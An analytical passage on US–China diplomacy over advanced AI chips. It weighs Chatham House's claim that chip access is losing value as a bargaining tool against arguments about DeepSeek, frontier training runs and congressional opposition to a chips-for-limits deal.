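Chatham House argues that the Biden and Trump administrations made the same mistake in treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It cites smuggling and training methods that need less computing power, and argues that countries increasingly benefit from AI by using it widely, often with small models that do not need the best chips. If so, an offer of chips will lose value every year, and a diplomatic strategy built on it will fail once the other side can manage without the chips.

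The best reply is that a bargaining tool only has to be worth something to the other side when the offer is made, even if it is not a permanent chokepoint. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips, and China cared enough about access to rented chips to threaten countermeasures over it. China's few orders for the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier chip, are weak evidence of how it would respond to a dependable offer of the best ones. If the value of such an offer is falling, that is a reason to make it soon.

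Chatham House's point about widespread use also applies more to economic competition than to the most dangerous systems. A country might get most of the economic benefit of AI from small models, but an agreement on frontier AI would mainly cover large training runs. Those still need thousands of chips, even if better methods reduce the number each year.

The reply is less persuasive about whether the United States could make a credible offer. Some members of Congress reject the idea of a trade. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. If that view prevails, the controls can still slow China down, but the United States cannot offer to lift them in exchange for limits on AI. The administration has been willing to trade access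 to chips, but in return for rare earths and investment. China would have to believe that chip sales promised in return for limits on training would continue through the next tariff dispute and under the next president.
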